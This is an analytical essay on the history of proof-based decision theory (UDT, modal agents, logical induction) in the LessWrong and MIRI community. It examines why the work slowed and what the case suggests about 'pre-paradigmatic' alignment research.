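| Dai's LessWrong posts on decision theory | 7 in 2009 | 3 from 2010 to 2013 |
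| Private mailing list | 2010 and early 2011 | Dormant by May 2014 |
| MIRI workshops in the main series | 7 from November 2012 to May 2014 | 2 from June 2014 to November 2016 |
| Forum posts on modal UDT | November 2014 to early 2015 | No modal titles among the six posts in MIRI's October 2018 newsletter |

The work slowed twice. The volunteers of 2009 and 2010 had slowed somewhat by 2011, before the workshops began. The larger slowdown came after 2015, when researchers moved from provability logic to logical inductors. The work never stopped entirely, and people were still proving new results about FairBot in 2026.

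### A shortage of problems that people could solve

In 2011, people were already asking why so few others had joined them. In *What we're losing* (Goetz, 2011), a LessWrong user complained that general advice about rationality was replacing discussion of specific questions in philosophy and AI. A commenter who was almost certainly Dai replied that there were plenty of unsolved theoretical problems and asked what was stopping people from working on them. The commenter had thought of writing a post called "Drowning in Rationality Problems", but worried that it would put people off.

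Slepnev had turned two problems into short questions for MathOverflow, where mathematicians solved both within an hour. The bottleneck was putting problems into that form, which Slepnev found slow and difficult. He thought the Singularity Institute's staff weren't much faster at it.

The fullest answer came from a commenter who was apparently Nesov, since the comment describes the writer's own attempts to extend ambient decision theory. The commenter argued that the field lacked the tools that would suggest "actionable open problems that we could assign to metaphorical grad students". Without such problems, most people had little hope of success and little idea of what it would look like. In the commenter's view, academia avoids this problem by rewarding people for extending existing work in known ways. Most of the results are useless by themselves, but they gradually add up. The commenter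 carried on despite expecting to produce nothing very useful, and attributed this to being "a relatively strange creature".

Another reader gave more personal reasons. This reader found it almost impossible to put down a concrete puzzle, even after 15 hours, but didn't feel that way about a list of open problems. The reader thought the private mailing list had drawn attention away from LessWrong. They also disliked LessWrong's censorship of an earlier discussion, after which one of the site's most technical contributors had left. Dai couldn't see why the censorship should put anyone off the subject itself.

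Nesov's explanation fits the later dates well. Modal agents supplied the small, exact problems that had been missing, such as which agents cooperate with which, and Barasz and Herreshoff's software could check the answers. Activity then rose, though MIRI's workshops also contributed, so the supply of problems explains only part of the rise. By the end of 2015 the participants had settled many of these questions, and those that remained, such as what makes a modal agent optimal, were again hard to state. The recent work in Lean also fits the explanation, because it began when AI systems could take over much of the tedious proving.

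### Problems that stayed open

Dai's 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists seven obstacles. Dai had tried to solve these problems, or hoped others would, before mostly giving up decision theory for metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works.

1. People care about themselves in particular, but UDT's utility function scores whole histories of the world and has no place for "me".
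2. The obvious way of being updateless about logic doesn't clearly prevent commitment races.
3. UDT treats rival views on how to reason when you may have copies as different preferences. It is unclear whether that is right, or where such preferences would come from.
4. A few CDT agents can do better than the UDT agents around them.
5. Game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
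6. UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do.
7. Nobody knows how to define logical conditionals or counterfactuals so that they lead to reasonable decisions.

The prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier can illustrate the fourth problem. Suppose 90% of a large population uses UDT, the rest use CDT, and random pairs play without knowing which theory their opponent uses. If the UDT agents cooperate, each gets an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than the 1 each would get if they all defected. But a CDT agent defects and gets an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so it has no reason to become a UDT agent. Dai therefore asked on what basis anyone could call UDT a clear advance.

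One reader didn't think this was serious, arguing that an agent always benefits when others think its choice is linked to theirs and it knows it isn't, just as it benefits from knowing it can cheat without being caught. This explains why the CDT agents do well, but it doesn't answer Dai's question, because the original case for UDT was partly that an agent would choose to adopt it.

Dai recalled that UDT looked like clear progress early on because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew that the remaining problems would stay open for so long. This plausibly explains gradual discouragement, but it explains less well why the work slowed when it did. Slepnev had listed several related problems in 2010, before the workshops, and the subject's busiest years still followed.

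Fallenstein's counterexample to modal UDT, from the period of the separate forum, better explains the loss of momentum. It showed that a precise definition of "leads to" could give a wrong answer with no sign that anything was wrong. In 2016, logical induction gave researchers another approach to try. Together these explain why researchers changed their methods, but not why so few new people joined them.

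### Fear of helping unsafe AI

At the time, Dai gave a different reason for having mostly stopped working on decision theory, which was that it seemed to help "UFAI as much as FAI", that is, unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI. Dai gave this reason in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a discussion from about March 2012 of a report on a 2011 Singularity Institute workshop. Readers in that discussion were considering which technologies to speed up.

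Dai's argument was roughly that even a complete solution to decision theory would leave so many other problems that the chance of building a friendly AI soon was tiny. But a dangerous AI might need only an approximately correct decision theory. Dai thought that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, would fail because its decision theory was wrong, and that people trying to build practical versions hadn't noticed. Telling them could bring dangerous AI closer. Dai concluded that it would be better to wait until emulated or enhanced human minds could do the work more safely.

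A commenter, apparently Nesov again, replied that decision theory was inseparable from the theory of friendly AI. The commenter said that thinking about decisions had clarified what beliefs and preferences are, and that if everybody stopped, they would "lose automatically". A few people's silence would hardly delay dangerous AI, the commenter argued, so even a small chance of success was worth taking, and the group could start keeping its results secret once they were strong enough to matter. Dai answered that the group made up a large share of the people trying to get decision theory right for AI, so their choices might matter more than they seemed to. He added that secrets are very hard to keep.

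Dai and Nesov were arguing over small probabilities. The workshop's participants had put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI arrived before brain emulation, and both Dai and Nesov thought it was lower.

Dai's reason doesn't closely match even Dai's own record. Dai's posts on decision theory had become rare two years earlier, and two more came afterward, one on bargaining in March 2012 and one on the problems behind UDT that June. When someone later asked why Dai was going to a MIRI workshop despite these reservations, Dai admitted to conflicting motives and to being curious about what the participants would do with decision theory.

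Others seem to have continued, since MIRI held its first research workshop that November. In 2014 a reader asked whether the new Google group might help a hobbyist build a dangerous AI. One reply was that the research hardly touched on how to build anything, and another was that small steps eventually add up. The worry may have led one of the subject's most important contributors to stop working on it, but it can't explain the fall after 2015. Nothing in this history suggests that proof-based agents helped anyone build a more capable AI system.

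### A few people and one institute

The field had so few contributors that losing one mattered. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (Bensinger, 2021), a conversation between MIRI researchers and philosophers at Open Philanthropy, Garrabrant remarks that "the field is small enough that whatever Abram [Demski] says is the 'standard view'". A field that small can seem to stall when two or three people change jobs or interests.

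The work had also come to depend on MIRI. Nearly all the participants in the first seven workshops were outsiders, but six of the 13 at the ninth worked for MIRI, including Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Critch and Garrabrant. Their jobs gave them time for research that volunteers had done in the evenings, but also made the research subject to MIRI's plans.

Those plans changed several times. MIRI turned to mathematical research in 2013, while Luke Muehlhauser was executive director, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Soares, who had helped write the modal UDT software in February 2015, succeeded him later that year. In 2016 MIRI and an Oxford institute ran a 22-day series of talks to bring together AI scientists interested in safety. MIRI's workshop list also includes a meeting on machine learning, with topics such as generative adversarial networks, in which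 two neural networks train against each other.

In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing much of its research by default, a little like the secrecy Nesov had suggested in 2012. Shlegeris wrote in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that he mostly did "nondisclosed-by-default" technical work and could not answer many questions about it. Counts of public posts may therefore understate how much work continued after 2018. MIRI later admitted that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. Since 2023 it has prioritised policy and public communication and has called for an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

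Dependence on MIRI explains a good deal of the slowdown, but these last decisions came too late to have started it. Researchers at MIRI had already moved to logical inductors by 2017, while they still had jobs there. The later decisions left nobody to organise a return to proof-based work, and there were no more week-long meetings like the one where PrudentBot was developed from a Haskell program and a half-finished definition.

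### Why safe AI was supposed to need decision theory

MIRI could change its plans fairly easily because people had never agreed on what decision theory was for. In its early years, the institute hoped to build a friendly, self-improving AI itself. A commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, criticises that plan as a serious strategic mistake because it relied on a small team with perhaps one philosopher. But a team that intends to write such an AI from scratch does have to decide how the program will choose. The need is less obvious when a group only advises others, or when a system learns its behaviour from data.

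In 2018 the AI researcher Michael Cohen challenged Yudkowsky on Facebook to explain why an aligned superintelligence that used CDT would fail. Cohen was more than 99% sure that such a system would turn out well. Yudkowsky answered with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the second player uses LDT (logical decision theory, Yudkowsky's name for the family that includes UDT and FDT) and is known to refuse anything below $9.99. A CDT agent will then offer $9.99 and keep one cent.

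Cohen thought a self-modifying AI would replace itself with something harder to exploit before it met such an opponent. Yudkowsky disagreed. A CDT agent considers only what its actions cause, so it would expect the LDT agent to keep refusing low offers from any successor it built. It would therefore build a successor, known in these discussions as "son of CDT", with the same weakness.

Cohen also replied that it was unclear which agents counted as sons. If the term covered every agent created after the first CDT agent, it covered nearly everything, because some people already use CDT. Cohen further argued that an AI powerful enough to secure a good future would stop dangerous rivals from being built. Another participant added that the successor could hide where it came from.

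Cohen's point about rivals seems strong when applied to the first powerful AI, and Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought a CDT agent might be good enough for a limited task, as long as it considered only a narrow range of things and couldn't freely modify itself. But he still wanted its designers to understand the more sophisticated theory, so that they would know which restrictions were needed. He compared them to programmers choosing a simple sorting method, who inspire more confidence if they also understand the complicated one.

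MIRI staff also gave a broader reason that didn't depend on exploitation. They thought the puzzles about counterfactuals and cooperation revealed gaps in the current understanding of good reasoning, and that engineers with those gaps would be working blind. They weren't trying to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". Soares compared decision theory to the law of gravity, because knowing that law isn't enough to build a rocket but makes the job much easier.

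In a 2018 discussion, a machine learning researcher objected that UDT and logical induction were little help in understanding AlphaGo or OpenAI Five, which had learned to play games at a very high level. The researcher expected the same to be true of the first powerful AI systems, which might then help people solve the theoretical problems. Someone replied that older theory, such as probability and game theory, had been a great help in building systems like these. The researcher accepted that the newer theory might matter as much if it succeeded as well. If powerful AI arrived soon, the researcher would be surprised if the theory had succeeded by then, but wasn't sure what to expect if it took longer.

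In 2026 LessWrong readers were still asking why the Singularity Institute had given decision theory such priority. Dai had recently recalled a fear that an AI with the wrong theory might give in to threats from distant agents, lose commitment races or fail to cooperate with other AIs. The reader who started a thread on the question found this fear surprising, because they expected a self-improving AI to notice and fix such weaknesses.

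One commenter replied that different starting theories lead to different end points, so CDT would become son of CDT, not FDT. Another compared decision theories to values, on which intelligent beings needn't converge. A third expected much more agreement, at least within broad classes of agents, and said that decision theory questions came up in most conversations about AI strategy. That commenter would have invested in the subject in MIRI's situation 15 years earlier, but no longer expected harder thinking to produce quick breakthroughs.

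Dai would have preferred an AI that first became good at philosophy and then worked out decision theory, but saw a serious risk that it would do the philosophy badly. Yudkowsky had rejected this approach in 2012. He argued that a philosophical problem is hard because nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer, so nobody can program a computer to carry it out.

The broader aim of better understanding is a stronger defence of the proof-based work than the argument from exploitation, which concerns which decision theory an agent uses and can be made without mentioning proofs. But better understanding is a very open-ended goal, and researchers can't use it to decide which puzzles matter or when they have done enough. People who already found the puzzles fascinating didn't need that guidance, but a newcomer choosing between this work and an experiment on a neural network might have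 needed it.

### Machine learning and Open Philanthropy's doubts

Open Philanthropy faced a similar choice about what to fund. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, assessed the research that MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which covered decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty and the problem of trusting a more powerful successor. Dewey and colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this research, but had not produced one they found persuasive.

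Dewey put the chance that such theory would apply to advanced AI at about 25%. Dewey gave the theory a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if it matured and they did little other alignment research. But Dewey was about 75% confident that other research looked more promising, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. After allowing for this, Dewey gave the theory about a 10% chance of being very helpful.

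The main reason was a lack of precedents. Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix its behaviour. AIXI had been around for years, but the most Dewey had heard from machine learning researchers was that two found it inspiring. Open Philanthropy had also sent five of MIRI's papers to seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Their reviews suggested that the work would do little to reduce risk compared with other research.

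Dewey thought much better of the decision theory as philosophy, and was "pretty sure" it was a significant step forward. Few professional philosophers had taken it up, but Dewey blamed this on social factors and poor communication, partly because a few who had studied it seriously were impressed. Dewey didn't think this explanation applied to AI researchers, who had shown plenty of interest in some of MIRI's other topics.

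Soares replied that basic theory often has to come first, citing the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Small early choices can also cause problems decades later. In the 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text instead of storing its length, which still causes security flaws. Soares expected most design errors in an advanced AI to stop short of catastrophe. Usually the system wouldn't work, or its developers would see that it was misaligned but not know how to fix it.

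These are good examples of useful theory, but they are all theories that succeeded, and Dewey was asking whether this one would. So far, Dewey's view of which methods would matter seems more accurate. The leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from human writing and feedback, and developers don't use provability logic to align them.

The growth of machine learning fits the dates better than most of the other explanations. MIRI was holding events on machine learning by 2016, just as the modal work faded, and anyone joining the field after that could test ideas on real systems. Dewey's assessment came a year after *Logical Induction*, too late to have started the decline. It didn't deprive the subject of money either. Dewey thought MIRI was about the right size and wanted to support some of this research because few others would, though the assessment gave no strong reason to help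 it grow.

### Work that continued in other forms

Kosoy disputed that the subject had stalled. In a 2023 reply to Dai's list, she argued that all seven problems reduced to two questions in her own research. One was how infra-Bayesian agents bargain. The other was a difficulty in *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, her theory of agents that don't assume a boundary between themselves and the world. The theory seems to imply that an agent can't count any experience as worse than no experience, which is hard to accept as a description of human values. Kosoy was looking for a way to change the mathematics to avoid this, but hadn't found one.

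She also had a tentative answer to the problem of the successful CDT agents. She pictured self-modification as a slow learning process that selects a faster one. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent learning this way would choose to become one of her bargaining agents. In Dai's version with three agents, at least one kind of bargaining agent would do no worse than CDT, so a CDT agent could switch without loss if it chose the right kind.

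Dai was still "comfortable" calling most of the problems wide open. Dai admitted to being sceptical of new ideas in general, a habit that had "backfired spectacularly" when Bitcoin's inventor got in touch and Dai paid little attention. But some people who had studied Kosoy's theory in detail were also less optimistic about it than she was. Kosoy agreed that the problems were open but said there had been some progress.

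Demski has also continued to work on UDT. The LessWrong page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he last edited in May 2026, describes agents that can revise some of their starting probabilities without fully updating on what they see. His defence of the idea in August 2024 drew 29 comments. In the 2021 conversation with Open Philanthropy's philosophers, he said that nearly everyone who had thought hard about the subject agreed agents control the choices of others who sufficiently resemble them. People still disagreed about whether to be updateless and whether to use conditionals or counterfactuals, and Demski himself had at times thought updatelessness was doomed.

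Kosoy is therefore right about the wider subject. People are still working on the questions behind UDT, now within theories of learning and probability, but they mostly don't use proof search there. Kosoy's reply mentions modal UDT only in a footnote, as a comparison. The main part of proof-based decision theory that remains in the 2021 conversation is Troll Bridge, which Demski uses to show where EDT fails. LessWrong users still argue about the foundations. One post from July 2026 proposes that the site's decision theory is really a theory of commitment, and another, 12 days later, tells readers to stop doing decision theory without metaphysics.

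## What the case says about alignment research without agreed methods

People often explain slow progress in alignment by calling the field "pre-paradigmatic". Proof-based decision theory is a good test of that explanation because the people working on it had shared methods for a few years.

### Kuhn's paradigms

The word "paradigm" in this sense comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued in 1962 that scientists spend most of their time doing "normal science", in which they admire the same few past solutions and model new work on them. *Paradigms and theory choice in AI* explains that a paradigm gives scientists puzzles, tools for solving them, and common standards for judging answers, so they needn't defend their basic assumptions in every paper. Puzzles that resist solution sometimes build up until scientists replace the paradigm, so in Kuhn's view science doesn't advance simply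 by piling up facts. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each start from scratch and disagree about which facts matter.

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, has a paradigm in this sense. Its papers usually prove one of a few standard kinds of result, and a trained reader can see what a paper adds without knowing who wrote it. It is rarely this easy to see what an alignment paper adds.

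### The label and its critics

Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, says on its page *Pre-paradigmatic* that people often apply this label to both agent foundations and alignment in general, because researchers have no agreed concepts, theories or methods. According to Dovetail, researchers do agree on a cluster of problems, and much of the group's own work is looking for definitions.

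The alignment researcher John Wentworth had hoped that the field would soon become paradigmatic. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, called that hope "basically dead". Some shared methods had formed, but around problems that Wentworth thought easy and beside the point. Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice tries to find out how to make an AI system reveal what it knows, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other. He produces small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter.

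One reviewer later replied to the post that alignment, including agent foundations, was growing every year, and that much of this supposed search under the streetlight was a sensible preference for problems people can solve. Another reviewer found the description insightful but disliked the idea of alignment as a field with one given problem, and wanted a field that aims at deep scientific understanding.

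Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, sees a "partial paradigm shift" towards practical experiments that began around OpenAI's founding. In *What just happened*, he calls the shift partial because its main theorist, Christiano, never managed to turn it into a research strategy that others couldn't bend to their own purposes.

Some people doubt that the word "pre-paradigmatic" is much use. A participant in *Conversation about paradigms* didn't get the sense that people who use it share a precise meaning, and thought most of them hadn't read Kuhn, whose theory is itself disputed. Another LessWrong user, who had read Kuhn, concluded that a paradigm wins by solving problems that rival schools already consider important. On that reading, researchers should look for such problems instead of explaining their own outlook at length. Proof-based decision theory solved one such problem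 when it got differently written programs to cooperate, which is the part of the theory that game theorists took up.

### A small paradigm

From about 2013 the group had most of what Kuhn describes in normal science. FairBot's cooperation with itself was the model solution, and people repeatedly adapted its Löbian argument. They wrote agents in the same logic, GL, had plenty of puzzles, and by 2015 had a tutorial and a solver. Results built on one another, and several people in turn improved the optimality theorem for modal UDT.

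The group even went through a small crisis of the kind Kuhn described. Within about two years of Fallenstein's counterexample to modal UDT, most of its members had moved to logical inductors, but they kept working on the old puzzles.

The group never had an agreed way to tell whether a theorem brought safe AI any closer. This was partly deliberate. Ngo recalls Soares saying in 2015 that MIRI's research was guided by the question of what people still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. In a 2018 dialogue, Yudkowsky warned readers against drawing direct links from the research to its applications. Members could therefore agree that a proof was correct and still disagree about whether it mattered. In a 2026 comment on *What just happened*, an early contributor, apparently Slepnev, wrote that agent foundations has little connection to the AI systems people are now building and is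 "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Ngo, by contrast, is excited about it as a way to align neural networks.

Kuhn's theory doesn't require a field's puzzles to serve an outside goal. Pure mathematicians work well with shared problems and standards of proof, and nobody expects their theorems to prevent a disaster. Alignment research does have an outside goal, so its researchers need to agree on which puzzles serve that goal as well as on how to solve them. The term "pre-paradigmatic" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of agreement, and the researchers working on proof-based decision theory had agreed only on how to solve their puzzles.

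The label therefore explains the outcome poorly. The work slowed just after the group came closest to a paradigm. Meanwhile, research on aligning neural networks grew quickly under the same label, so a lack of agreed methods evidently doesn't stop a field from attracting people. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that matches new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

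A defender of the label could answer that a paradigm shared by a dozen people isn't a paradigm for alignment. Outsiders had no reason to adopt modal agents, and one LessWrong reader argued that studying a pre-paradigmatic field is unattractive because people will eventually throw away at least 80% of its output. I think this helps explain the shortage of newcomers. It doesn't explain why activity rose in 2013 and fell after 2015, since outsiders faced the same prospect throughout.

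The newer research also has gaps. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers, mostly on training from human feedback and on safety testing. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded this pilot alone and plans a sample of at least 30 papers. Proof-based decision theory did better, because forum readers checked its arguments and computers have now checked many of the theorems about modal agents.

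On the other hand, researchers who work with real models can at least try to measure alignment, which nobody could do for modal UDT. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their written specifications, though the improvement isn't keeping up with the rising stakes.

People also disagree about what progress would look like. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* summarizes Ngo's retrospective as arguing that science advances by developing new concepts that link up into a new picture of the world. By that standard, the concept of a "spurious counterfactual" was an advance, even if nobody building an AI system ever uses it. *Conversation about paradigms* includes a proposal to check such judgements by looking at how highly researchers at the time rated the results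 that people now count as progress. Robust cooperation has the most followers today of any result in this history, but Slepnev, who started that line of work, cared more about what makes an agent optimal.

The group's judgment of what mattered was therefore unreliable, but so was the machine learning community's. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, the AI researcher Leo Gao recalls that many academics disliked GPT-2 and that hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws, which later persuaded people that larger models would keep improving.

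### Lessons, and reasons to doubt them

Some people conclude that forums are fast but lose results. LessWrong readers corrected Slepnev's posts quickly, but a later user of the site had to rediscover the chicken rule. A commenter on Wentworth's post defended forums for early work of this kind, writing that Einstein had done much of his own early-stage work alone, while LessWrong lets a group share half-finished thoughts. Another commenter wrote that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters in his lifetime and Einstein more than 14,500.

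Informal exchange is a normal part of science, but Darwin and Einstein also published, and nobody has to read their letters to learn evolution or relativity. Much of proof-based decision theory stayed in informal exchanges. Moving beyond them didn't necessarily require journals. A public list of ideas that had already failed would have saved readers in 2011 a good deal of effort.

A second lesson is that a founder's interests can set a field's problems. In 2025 Dai listed several of Yudkowsky's early positions that Dai thought were still harming AI safety. One was that researchers could put off questions about values but had to solve decision theory, which made decision theory look like the field's most important open philosophical problem. Another was that academic philosophers are bad at their jobs and philosophical problems aren't that hard, so alignment researchers could solve them along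 the way. Dai had argued against both positions, but "perhaps not hard enough", having personally benefited from them because they made an interest Dai already had seem centrally important.

Kosoy disagreed. She thought nobody can cleanly separate values from decisions, because a theory of agents has to cover both. She also thought that theoretical computer science had finally made the old philosophical problems tractable. Endless doubt, in her view, is as dangerous as overconfidence, since every useful idea starts out half-baked. But she also criticized MIRI in a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, blaming it for founder effects of its own and for neglecting earlier research. She added that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed.

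Yudkowsky's influence explains only part of this history, because Dai and Drescher were both writing about decision theory years before LessWrong existed. He gave people with this hobby an audience and a reason to think it was urgent, and his institute later paid some of them. Without him, there might have been a small literature on the same puzzles with no connection to AI safety.

Formal models made errors easy to find because their definitions were exact. Fallenstein's counterexample to modal UDT fits in a table with three rows, while Schwarz and the defenders of FDT could argue for years about what its suppositions mean. But a formalism also draws people towards the questions it can express, and GL, for example, has no exact way to state ASP. This looks like the streetlight effect that Wentworth describes, though it occurred in the kind of theory he would like more people to do. The drift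 away from ASP wasn't permanent, since Demski took it up again in 2017.

A commenter on Wentworth's post raised the underlying worry that theorists of agency get no regular sign that they are heading for something useful and not "just a bunch of cool math". Garrabrant's recollections give this some support. *Embedded Agency* began with MIRI's existing work, and Garrabrant then tried to explain what justified that work. He believes the text didn't mention AI at all before it was edited.

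In the discussion of Ngo's retrospective, a critic said that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. The reply was that motion and life also looked too complicated before Newton and Darwin, and that people can't easily tell a messy subject from one they don't yet understand. This is true, but it defends any abstract theory equally well, so it isn't a reason to study modal agents in particular.

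Asking researchers to show that their work is useful has risks too. Ngo describes how a colleague at OpenAI presented WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, as an alignment project, arguing roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch Ngo counts among the events that most accelerated AI. If such a loose argument was enough, requiring every project to explain how it helps would have filtered out very little.

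The last lesson is that joining an established discipline preserves work. Critch's theorem appeared in a logic journal, and game theorists still build on it. But researchers in a discipline keep what they already have a use for. When LaVictoire and colleagues wrote up modal agents for an AI conference, they left out the section on optimality. Universities also have trouble keeping up with AI companies. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science isn't set up to support training frontier models. This limitation matters little for logic, which needs hardly any hardware.

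Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside neural networks, is a useful comparison. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), much of its early research also appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, and it developed apart from the academics who were already interpreting language models. The academics complained that the newcomers overlooked a rich body of earlier work, and the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe two parallel communities but find that the older one now embraces the word "mechanistic" for the whole field. *Unboxing the Black Box* presents academia's adoption of the word as less certain.

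Interpretability also started on forums and neglected earlier literature, yet it grew, so those two things can't be enough to stop a field from growing. A LessWrong user who compared it with theories of agency argued that interpretability could get started because there were networks to examine, whereas theorists of agency had no artificial agents on which to test a prediction. That difference seems to me more important than where either group published.

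### One case

People look for lessons in this history because the work slowed down, which makes it a biased sample. Other small groups may have had the same habits and done well, and at least one, in interpretability, apparently did. The group was also very small, and machine learning grew rapidly at the same time for unrelated reasons.

Nobody knows what more money would have done. One defender of agent foundations wrote in 2026 that only a few people have ever come close to trying to build a physics-like theory of intelligence, compared with the enormous effort that has gone into deep learning. More researchers might have found such a theory. They might also have produced many more modal agents, since the group lacked ways to choose problems and was short of people. Funders would have had little evidence to guide them. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* noted that it is hard to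 decide whom to support if good work can look like nothing for years.

The effect of earlier publication is just as uncertain. A 2012 paper on the oracle agent might have attracted logicians, who might have found the flaw in modal UDT sooner. Or it might have brought few of its readers to UDT, as Critch's paper did.
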